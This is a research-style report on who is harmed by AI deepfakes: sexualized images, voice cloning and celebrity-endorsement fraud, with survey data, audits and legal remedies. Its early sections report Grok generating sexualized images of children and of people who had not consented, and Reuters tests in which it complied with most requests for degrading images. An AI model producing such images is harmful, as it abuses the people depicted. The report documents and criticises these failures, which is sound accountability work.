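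The counts of minors also need careful interpretation. Bouchaud manually checked the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Some images showed children under five. Many of the others showed teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests to Grok. Other users then asked Grok for sexual or degrading versions.

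CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 in all. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could widen that range, because a model can't reliably tell a 17-year-old girl from a 19-year-old woman.

None of the three counts measured consent. CCDH classed a picture as sexualized if the person was in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. If a woman asked Grok to show her in a bikini, that picture would therefore count. Space Daily notes that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent.

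Indirect evidence suggests that many people asked Grok for pictures of others without their consent. In Bouchaud's sample of posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those, someone other than the original poster was calling on Grok. But the sample included ordinary questions as well as requests for pictures, so these figures don't show how often people requested pictures without consent.

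### Nine reporters and their own photographs

The counts include only the images Grok produced, not the requests it refused. Estimating how often a safeguard works requires sending requests and recording every answer. Nine Reuters reporters did this in January 2026, as The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable.

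Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on January 14–16 and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27–28. In 17 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. When Grok did not comply, it sometimes returned an error message or a picture of someone else. It described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

Both rounds came after X announced its restrictions, so they can't show how much those restrictions helped. The fall from 82% to 67% isn't strong evidence of improvement either. If nothing had changed between the rounds, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten, and Reuters could not tell whether anything had changed.

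The test showed that Grok's safeguards were unreliable for photographs of people the model was unlikely to recognize. Grok complied with 74 of the 98 requests, so failures were common for requests like these. But we can't infer that it would have complied with 76% of all abusive requests, because the reporters chose their own wording, used only a few faces, and did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

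Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This is good evidence that AI tools can protect ordinary people.

Refusing every request in a small test is still only limited evidence that a tool's safeguards hold. If a tool fails on one in 50 such requests and the reporters sent it all 98, it would have about a 14% chance of refusing every one. Many of the requests also stated that the person had not consented, which made them easier to recognize as abusive. The result doesn't show how the tools would treat requests whose wording made the harm less obvious.

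### Do voice-cloning services check consent?

A small test can be more conclusive for voices, because it can show whether a service checks consent at all. In March 2025, the American consumer organization Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. With four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. They only had to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to use the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps that made misuse harder.

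If a company only requires users to tick a box confirming that they have consent to clone a voice, schoolteachers and film stars get the same weak protection. ElevenLabs also had a list of "no-go voices", which gave election candidates an automatic safeguard that private people lacked. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI tool protecting some people more than others, although the assessment of consent checks doesn't show how well the list worked.

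The results are 21 months old, and any of the six companies may have changed its checks since. There seems to be no newer independent test of the same kind.

### Famous people were poorly protected too

Grok has depicted politicians and altered pictures of celebrities, so AI tools do not simply protect public figures and neglect everyone else. Bouchaud found Grok images of Trump, Narendra Modi, Emmanuel Macron and other politicians, and saw no sign of safeguards against using them for propaganda. Conger and colleagues found actresses, musicians and popular influencers among the women whose pictures Grok had altered, so any special protection these women had was not enough.

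Sexualised deepfakes also remained on Grok after the restrictions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, as saying that Grok and X had made some changes but had still not reached the standard of other mainstream tools. OpenAI's opt-in rule also failed to keep Bryan Cranston out of Sora videos.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused to make sexualized images of little-known reporters. In the available evidence, the choice of tool mattered much more than the target's fame. In January 2026, a private person whose abuser used ChatGPT was probably safer from sexualized images than an actress whose abuser used Grok.

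### The comparison nobody has made

No 2026 study seems to have tested AI tools with comparable requests about well-known and unknown people and published the results for each group. Reuters used only its own reporters as subjects. Consumer Reports looked at consent checks, and the counts of Grok's images did not include refused requests.

Even a perfect count of Grok's images would not show whether it protected famous people better unless the number of requests were also known. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sexualized images show public figures and 9,500 show private people. If users had made 1,000 requests about public figures and 10,000 about private people, Grok would have blocked 50% of the requests about public figures and 5% of those about private people. If the same images had come from 500 requests about public figures and 19,000 about private people, it would have blocked none of the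 requests about public figures and half of those about private people.

X could answer the question for its own service, since it can see both the requests and the results. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. If those records include refused requests, investigators could also estimate separate block rates for famous and unknown people, at least for the abuse that took place on X.

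## Who is targeted by sexual deepfakes and harassment?

Most of the people in Grok's sexualized images were probably not famous, but that episode involved one tool over a few days. Wider evidence about victims comes from three kinds of measurement. Researchers can count the fake images, videos or tools they find online. They can survey a sample of people to estimate what share of a population has been victimized. Or they can estimate the risk to each person in a particular group, such as members of parliament.

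Counting fake videos and images can give a different picture of who is targeted than counting victims. An actress who appears in 1,000 fake videos adds 1,000 to a count of videos but is only one victim. Fifty schoolgirls who each appear in one fake picture are 50 victims, but they add nothing to a count of images if the pictures never leave a group chat.

### Counts of fakes and the tools that make them

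The Oversight Board cites a 2023 count by Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% targeted women. Security Hero is an online security company, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about online threats. Early counts like this one featured mostly actresses, singers and other entertainers, mainly because the researchers sampled public pornography sites, where people post to reach an audience and strangers search for names they know. Early face-swapping software also needed a lot of footage of the target, which few private people had online. A fake of a colleague interests mainly people in the same office and is shared by private message, where researchers can't search for it.

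*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) offers a more careful count, of tools instead of videos. It covers models that people had fine-tuned to generate pictures of one particular person and shared on two websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Making such a model can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers analyzed the models' names, descriptions, tags and download figures, but did not generate any pictures.

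On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. They also hand-labeled 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, across both sites. Of these, 2,083 reproduced identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names.

These are counts of deepfake generators, and nobody knows how many of the pictures made with them were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". The tags may understate the sexual uses, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

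The 100 most downloaded deepfake models mostly depicted famous people: 46 were of people in film and television, 25 of musicians, 14 of pornographic performers and 13 of internet personalities. But those 100 models accounted for only about 10% of downloads. The other roughly 34,000 averaged fewer than 400 downloads each, and some depicted people few would call celebrities. Uploaders tagged more than 1,100 models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one targeted woman had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

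The study was still bound to find mostly well-known people, because Hawkins and colleagues searched for the tag "Celebrity" and left Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads out of their hand-labeled sample. Someone who trains a model on a classmate's holiday photographs has little reason to publish it, and few strangers would download it. The study therefore shows that people make these tools for targets who are barely known, but not how often.

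A survey of American teenagers suggests that public counts miss much of this content. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers in the fall of 2025. Of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 64% had seen celebrities in it and 24% had seen themselves or people they knew. When the teenagers or someone they knew had made the content, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew, and 35% said it showed celebrities or other public figures. The most common ways of sharing such content were disappearing posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%), so a search of public websites would find almost none of it.

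### What surveys find

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey of adults. In mid-2023, the polling company YouGov asked 16,693 adults in ten countries whether, since they turned 18, anyone had taken, created, stolen or shared a nude or sexual image of them without permission, or threatened to share one. Overall, 22.6% reported at least one of these.

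Only one of the five questions concerned fakes. It asked whether someone had digitally altered the respondent's face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way, and 8.0% said yes. This wording covers crude cut-and-paste edits as well as AI-made fakes. In an earlier paper led by Umbach, only 1.2% said someone had made "deepfake" sexual images of them. Wording alone can therefore change the apparent rate several times over.

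In a newer survey, researchers led by RMIT University in Australia asked more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States specifically about AI-generated image abuse. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced at least one form of it as adults. This figure includes threats to release an image as well as making or sharing one, so the share who know that somebody made a fake of them may be lower.

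Google contributed to both projects. Umbach works there, and RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists the company's Trust & Safety Research team as a collaborator. The results don't obviously favor technology companies, and Nicola Henry of RMIT used the newer results to argue that such companies should do more to prevent abuse. But Google makes image generators, so a survey without its involvement would be a useful check.

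The newest figure for American teenagers comes from *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a report by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. About 4% of the 657 teenagers asked said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them.

| Who answered | What they reported | All | Men or boys | Women or girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
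| 16,693 adults in ten countries, 2023 | Someone digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way | 8.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Over 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the US, published 2026 | Someone used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them, shared one or threatened to | 7% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| 657 US teenagers aged 13–17, 2025 | Someone created deepfake nudes of them | 4% | 5% | 2% |

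Thorn's 4% represents only about 26 teenagers. Thorn's earlier *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found 6%, but with so few cases the difference is weak evidence that the problem is shrinking. Both figures could be too low, because children can't report fakes they don't know about. The newer survey may also have missed cases because it recruited children through their parents, who had to consent.

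The Common Sense Media survey gives a similar figure. Of the 44% of teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 11% had seen such content depicting themselves, which is about 5% of all teenagers. Some of them may have made it themselves.

One survey found a much higher rate than the others. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18, in which more than a third said that someone had used AI to make non-consensual sexual images of them. That is about nine times Thorn's rate, a gap too large for chance to explain, so the two surveys must have had very different samples or questions. Until someone explains the difference, the lower estimates are safer because two separate surveys produced roughly similar results.

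Sexual deepfakes also affect children outside the rich countries where most of these surveys took place. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports on a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL, in which at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. That total is presumably a projection from a much smaller sample. In some of these countries, the rate was as high as one child in 25. This is similar to Thorn's 4% but more alarming, because it covers a single year rather than a teenager's whole life so far.

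### Why do men report more abuse?

Women make up almost all of the targets in counts of online material, but men report more AI-generated abuse in surveys. Both results can be right, because people publish fakes mainly for viewers who want to see women. Surveys also include abuse that never reaches a public site, such as blackmail, which criminals increasingly aim at men.

Some women may also not know that they are victims. Umbach and colleagues point out that men sometimes share intimate images of women privately to bond with each other or show off. Some men, however, reported incidents they regarded as jokes. One Australian, for example, described fun among soldiers.

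Careless answers are another possible explanation, and they distort the results more when the true rate is low. Suppose that 3% of men are victims and that 2% of the rest say yes by mistake or for fun. The survey would then find a rate of about 5%, and two in five of the men counted as victims would not be victims. The survey companies screen for careless respondents, but a few always get through. None of the surveys can show how much each explanation contributes. So although women are the great majority of people in public sexual deepfakes, they may not be the great majority of all victims.

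The gender gap also varies by country. In South Korea, women were nearly twice as likely as men to report being victims of image-based abuse of all kinds (24.0% against 13.6%), while in Belgium more men than women did (18.4% against 13.4%). The overall rate ranged from 13.6% in Poland to 29.8% in Mexico. Adults under 35 were about twice as likely to be victims as older adults, and LGBTQ+ adults were nearly twice as likely as others. A young gay man who is not a public figure may therefore be at higher risk than an older man who appears on television.

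### The risk to women in politics

The best data on risk within a prominent group come from *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026). In July 2026, Shultz searched 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive photographs for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. He found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After adjusting for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, women's odds of appearing on these sites were 33 times men's.

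Women who were ministers or party leaders had substantially higher predicted exposure than other women in parliament. This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that fame itself raises the risk, because the women already do similar jobs. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes, although some of those laws were very new.

Shultz counted anyone he found "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, so "one in 14" does not mean that one in 14 women had a fake nude online. He worked from search results and did not download the pictures. Some politicians were on what he calls gateways, pages that put a named person's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to an app that digitally undresses people in photos. Others appeared only in old search results for pages that no longer worked.

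A second audit shows how much this definition matters. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men. But only eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes that were still online, or about one in 35 of the women. Another 22 members were on gateway pages. Some of the rest may never have been the subject of a fake, since pornography sites sometimes use a politician's name just to attract visitors from search engines.

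The broad definition is still useful because it includes gateway pages, where somebody has prepared the materials for a fake that may then exist only on a visitor's own computer. But the lower figure is the better measure of how many politicians are depicted in fakes on the open web.

Women journalists may face a similar risk, because their names and faces are also public and some people resent their work. No comparable audit of women journalists seems to exist.

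The "one in 14" figure for women in parliament and the 3.8% of women who reported AI-generated abuse in the RMIT survey don't show that politicians face about twice the risk, because the two figures were measured differently. The audits found material that the women themselves may never have seen, but missed anything in private chats. The survey could capture abuse in private chats, but missed material that respondents didn't know about. A fair comparison would search the same websites for a random sample of private women and ask the politicians the same survey questions.

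### High risk or many victims?

Even so, private people almost certainly make up most of the victims. Australia, Britain and the United States have about 340 million adults between them. If 7% have experienced AI-generated image abuse, as the survey suggests, that is about 24 million people. If nine in ten of those reports were mistaken, there would still be more than two million victims. Meta's list of public figures whose faces it looks for in scam advertisements has nearly 500,000 names worldwide, so public figures would be a minority of victims even if everyone on the list were one.

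Most of the children targeted are not famous either. The United States has roughly 21 million teenagers aged 13 to 17, so Thorn's 4% would mean more than 800,000 victims, and very few teenagers are famous.

Prominent women still face a considerable risk. A minister may be much more likely than a shop assistant to find deepfakes of herself on a pornography site, and strangers can make thousands of fakes of a well-known actress.

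### Who can cope with the harm?

There is good evidence about the effects on victims in general, but no survey here compares famous victims with unknown ones. Umbach and colleagues found that 61% of people who had experienced any image-based abuse reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report mental health effects and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. In the RMIT survey, which covered only AI-generated abuse, almost 87% reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, and women were more likely to fear for their safety, according to Xinhua.

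Almost half of the perpetrators in the ten-country survey were current or former partners. By contrast, strangers probably make most fakes of celebrities. A former partner may know where the victim lives and works, and who her friends and relatives are.

The Oversight Board concluded that public figures have better ways to report abuse than private people do, and some of the experts it consulted thought private people should get more protection because they have less access to the media and other resources. But public figures' resources vary. A film star usually has lawyers, staff and an audience for her denial, while a local politician or a freelance journalist may have the public exposure without the staff. A public denial can also send more people looking for the fake.

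Private people can defend themselves by withdrawing from view, which public figures can't do. Two-thirds of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake. Of those, 30% had made their accounts private, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often and 9% had deleted accounts. A member of parliament can't remove her official portrait, and an actress who disappears from public view may lose work. Withdrawing has drawbacks for teenagers too, and it does little against a classmate who already has their photographs.

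A child targeted by a sexual deepfake usually can't avoid the perpetrator. In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an app to make explicit fakes of more than 30 girls at their school. Common Sense Media reports that the school temporarily suspended only one of the boys, and that the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys responsible. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

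Many victims don't seek help. In the ten-country survey, 31% had told nobody, and 39% had reported the abuse to the police, a support agency or a platform. Among people who had tried each action the survey listed, more called it unhelpful than helpful. Counts of people who come forward are therefore a poor guide to the scale of the abuse. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from a British charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, describes hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves and said that someone had faked or manipulated the images. At the rate Thorn found in the United States, well over 100,000 British teenagers would be victims.

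The gravest danger reported to the Oversight Board is violence from a victim's own family. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organization that runs a helpline, told the Board about Pakistani women living in Italy and Britain who had been targets of AI-generated image abuse. Some later died in so-called honor killings, either in those countries or after being forced to travel to Pakistan. The organization gave no number, and its short public submission can't establish that the images caused the killings. But experts the Board consulted also said that in some conservative communities, a fake showing a woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence, even if everyone in it is fully dressed.

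## Who loses money to faked faces and voices?

When fraud uses a faked face or voice, the person deceived usually loses the money, but the person impersonated is also a victim. A sexual deepfake, by contrast, mainly harms the person it shows. Fake endorsements use a famous face to persuade strangers to invest in something or buy it. Fake family or workplace calls use a cloned voice to persuade someone who knows that voice, such as a grandmother who believes her grandson has been in an accident, or a clerk who believes the boss wants an urgent payment.

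To fake an endorsement, a scammer needs a face that many viewers recognize and trust. A cloned-voice call works only on the few people who know the voice, so the scammer needs a recording of a private person and the phone number of that person's relative or colleague.

### How a $350 investment became a $900,000 loss

In the summer of 2025, Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency platform. She told CTV News that the fake Carney promised the Bank of Canada would back a C$350 investment. She signed up and paid, and someone then phoned to say her money had already tripled.

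Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 raised by mortgaging her condominium. Her account on the fake platform showed her money almost doubling. After her last payment the calls stopped, and about $900,000 was gone. *Your Face Is Not Yours* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that she cashed in a $650,000 retirement fund and took a $35,000 credit card advance. With the mortgage, that totals $985,000, which would explain why the AI Incident Database's *Judy Skene* entry puts the loss at nearly $1 million.

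The deepfake brought in only the first $350. The much larger payments followed phone calls and a false account balance, neither of which required a famous face. But the callers reached her through the advertisement, so blocking it would probably still have saved her, unless she had come across another like it.

CP24 (2026) reported that a second Ontario woman lost $83,000 after watching similar videos. According to SmarterArticles, she first invested $13,000, then another $70,000 after months of daily calls from a man who had become something like a friend.

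Such advertisements were common in Canada. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, found more than 40 Facebook pages running AI-generated advertisements disguised as news during the 2025 election campaign. Their study for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) also identified seven deepfake videos of Carney, most styled as television news. Meta had banned real news from its platforms in Canada, so users had no real bulletins on the same platform to compare with the fake ones.

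### Where could a safeguard act?

| Step | Fake endorsement | Cloned-voice call |
|---|---|---|
| Making the fake | The AI tool can block a famous name, face or voice | The cloning service can check that the speaker agrees |
| Reaching the target | The platform can review the advertisement and match the face | The phone company can block suspicious numbers, but it doesn't listen to the call |
| Winning trust | Other users can report the post, and the platform can label it | The listener can hang up and ring the relative or boss back |
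| Taking the money | A bank can question, delay or refuse the payment | A bank can do the same, and an employer can require a second person's approval |
| Afterwards | Banks can freeze or refund the money | Banks can freeze or refund the money |

The early safeguards are much stronger against fake endorsements than against fake calls from relatives, because a company can put Carney on a list and look for fakes of him. Ordinary people aren't on these lists, so a grandson's voice is protected from cloning only if the cloning service checks for consent. Four of the six companies that Consumer Reports assessed in 2025 did not. Once a caller has the clone, only the intended victim hears it.

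People often fail to detect synthetic speech. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study by Müller and Choong in which 1,768 participants judged recordings from 138 speech systems. They missed nearly three in ten of the synthetic clips, and nearly four in ten of those from the best commercial services. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice better than a participant knows a stranger's, but she has to judge it over the phone while frightened for him. Calling him back on his usual number is a better check because it doesn't require her to judge the voice.

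Once a victim makes a payment, it no longer matters whether the person being impersonated is famous. For example, a bank that holds a large transfer for a day protects a customer whether the scammer faked a prime minister or her grandson.

### The fake Ronaldo endorsement

The Oversight Board's May 2025 decision *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* shows how a platform can miss even a crude fake of a very famous man. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, seemed to urge people to download a game called Plinko. The voice, which did not match his lips, claimed that players could earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver. The link led to a different game.

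People viewed the post more than 600,000 times, and more than 50 users reported it. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report or the later appeal from the user who eventually took the case to the Board. Meta disabled a paid advertisement made from the post but left the post online, because disabling an advertisement did not trigger a check of the original. It removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

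Meta's rules forbid impersonating a famous person to defraud people, but its ordinary reviewers could not apply that rule. Meta enforced it only "on escalation", meaning a specialist team had to take up the case. The company argued that someone must first check whether the celebrity really endorsed the product, and that reviewers in different regions would disagree about what counts as a fake persona. The first concern is fair, since real footballers do advertise gambling.

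The Board replied that some fakes are obvious, and recommended giving ordinary reviewers a list of signs, such as lip movements that don't match the sound. It added that celebrities who make genuine endorsements probably have other protection against wrongful removal, through cross-check or a contact at Meta. If so, speaker privilege weakens Meta's argument for caution, because if Meta removed a celebrity's real advertisement by mistake, the celebrity could get it restored more easily than most users.

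The decision doesn't establish that anybody lost money to this video, but the Board found others like it. When it searched Meta's public ad library for "Plinko app", it found more than 3,900 active advertisements, including several videos with similar AI-generated endorsements. It also found ordinary posts in which a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promoted the game.

In its August 2025 reply, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, Meta said it was "assessing feasibility" and building tools to help reviewers match famous faces. It was still describing the same arrangement in the Oversight Board's 2026 case about the private woman in a sexualized video. Meta said it enforced rules against accounts that impersonate people separately, and dealt with impersonation in individual posts on escalation, for example when a scam used a famous person's image. The Board objected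 that this approach ignored the harm sexualized impersonation does to private people. The written rule favors famous people, but even they can't rely on it while so few reviewers are allowed to apply it.

### Does protecting celebrities protect everyone else?

Blocking fraud that uses a celebrity's face often protects ordinary people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 people who see a fake endorsement loses $10,000. A video with 600,000 viewers would cost six people $60,000 in all, and the celebrity would probably not be one of them. If a platform matches the celebrity's face and blocks the video, it protects all 600,000. Adding a private person's voice to a blocked-voice list might protect a dozen relatives and colleagues. This strengthens the case for starting with famous faces, as Meta's face matching does.

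The benefit depends on how easily scammers can switch to another face. If a platform blocks Carney, they may use a television presenter who is not on the list, or invent a financial adviser. This would make the scam somewhat less persuasive, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Advertisements are also cheap to replace. Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* cites research by the firm Fenimore Harper on a campaign that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. The scammers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 advertisements in a month, or roughly £84 each. Losing half of them to a filter would be a minor expense for a scammer who makes hundreds of thousands from a single victim.

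Blocking famous faces helps people other than celebrities, but it does nothing about cloned voices of private people. A platform therefore can't cite it as protection against every kind of impersonation.

### How much of the fraud involves AI?

The best official figures on AI-related losses are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025. For the first time, the FBI also published a breakdown of complaints that mentioned AI. These 22,364 complaints made up about 2% of the total and reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

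| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests at work) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and false trust, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |

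Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses, so fake endorsements probably cost victims far more than cloned-voice calls. The FBI puts losses to "distress" calls from supposed relatives at just over $5 million. Celebrity deepfakes account for only part of the $632 million lost to investment fraud, which also includes losses to scammers who used chatbots to write to thousands of people at once. The workplace figure likewise covers both AI-written emails and cloned voices.

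The true AI share could be larger, because victims who never realize that a video was fake won't mention AI. The FBI thinks this is common because total investment losses were so much higher than the AI-related part. That gap is weak evidence, since it would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

Many losses also go unreported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that real losses were about seven times what the FBI recorded, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That AI estimate is also about seven times the FBI's, so it appears to scale up the FBI's figure without new evidence about how often scammers use AI.

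News reports about deepfakes often quote a different number, $3.5 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded that much in losses to "imposter scams" in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud. That total covers scammers who pretend to be somebody else by any means, and much of this fraud needs no AI. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, according to the FTC (2026). The $3.5 billion probably also leaves out most fake endorsements, because the FTC counts investment scams separately. Investment scams cost $7.9 billion, according to *New FBI Report* by AARP, an American organization for people over 50.

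### Many victims or large losses?

The FTC's total for imposter scams comes mostly from a small number of very large losses. More than a million people reported such a scam, but about four in five of them lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). If each of the roughly 200,000 people who lost money had lost $700, the total would have been $140 million. The actual total was 25 times that, an average of about $17,500 per person. A few victims, like Skene, lose their homes or savings.

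People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints to the FBI but reported 39% of the losses. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age. However, Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, found that adults under 60 were more likely than older adults to report losing money to fraud, and much more likely to report losses to investment scams.

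Among people who lose money, older people lose more. In 2024 the median loss was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s, which AARP attributes partly to older people having more to lose. The averages are further apart than the medians. The FTC (2025) counted 109,580 people over 60 who reported losing nearly $2.4 billion, an average of about $22,000 each. It attributed most of the recent growth in losses to extraordinarily large individual losses.

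Safeguards meant to help the most people should therefore also protect younger adults who lose a few hundred dollars, but if the goal is to prevent financial ruin, they should focus on large transfers, such as an 86-year-old's retirement fund.

### Who pays afterwards?

Nobody seems to have repaid Skene. Her condominium fees and insurance payments bounced, and a friend, Pat Probert, started an online collection for her. According to ThreatCluster's *Elderly Woman Loses Nearly $1 Million in Deepfake Crypto Scam* (2026), a summary of local news reports, her bank had warned her, but she believed the scheme was real. If that is right, the bank could have stopped the payments only by delaying or refusing them. Banks are reluctant to refuse customers their own money, and most large transfers by older people are genuine.

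Speed matters most for recovering money. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 cases, and they froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake, or 72%, according to the FTC's report on older consumers. The FBI thought a freeze was worth attempting in these cases, so the rate for all fraud is surely much lower. In one case an older person wired $49,500 to a fake Microsoft help desk and reported it quickly, and the bank froze the whole sum. A freeze would seldom help someone who pays over several months and discovers the fraud at the end. Cryptocurrency makes recovery harder because no bank can reverse the payment once the coins have gone, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for about 74% of the AI-related losses.

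The FTC can sometimes win refunds, but they are small compared with losses. Its cases under a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies have obtained just over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people lost to imposter scams in 2025 alone. The rule doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson. The Supreme Court also made refunds harder to get when it decided, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the law the agency had mostly relied on did not allow courts to award money.

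Britain puts more of the loss on banks. Since October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required them to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious payments and accounts. But the cap is far below a loss like Skene's, and the rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments.

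Banks can fairly object that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Cavaglieri, writing for the consumer organization Which?, reports that more than half of the bank-transfer scams recorded in Britain in 2023 started on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Meta, which owns all three, also earns money from scam advertisements. It projected in internal documents that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, an estimate it later called "rough and overly-inclusive".

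Making platforms share the cost of refunds would give them a reason to check advertisements more carefully and ban suspicious advertisers sooner. Platforms would probably also reject more honest advertisements, and small businesses without a contact at the company would find it hardest to get those decisions reversed. Canada's government has not said who should pay. It said in the statement CP24 published that platforms, banks and police all had an important role in preventing scams.

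The law may give the impersonated person a clearer claim than the person who lost the money. SmarterArticles argues that Carney could sue over the use of his likeness, a type of claim Ontario's courts have recognized since a 1971 case about a football player in a car company's promotion. The two women can sue for fraud. But all three would first have to find the scammers, who are probably abroad.

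## Who can get a fake removed, and how fast?

Since May 19, 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request. A schoolteacher and a film star have the same right to removal, but the film star can pay other people to do most of the work involved. The 48 hours begin only when the victim files the request. She first has to find the fake, and after filing she may face a platform that ignores her, an abuser she can't identify and new copies on other sites.

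### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made publishing NCII a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the Act applies broadly to sites and apps where people can share their own posts. A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

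The Act protects everyone, but it defines intimate images as only those showing nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini or underwear probably falls outside it. Many of the images Grok posted around New Year 2026 were of that kind.

The FTC enforces the platforms' duties. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and it has since opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, because the companies appeared to be violating the Act. It doesn't seem to have sued or fined anyone under the Act yet.

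The Justice Department went further in June and seized several websites that showed fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the campaign group NCOSE, describes the first domain seizures under the Act. Sites about celebrities are public and easy to find, while fakes of a schoolteacher may exist only in a group chat, so starting with the celebrity sites isn't necessarily favoritism.

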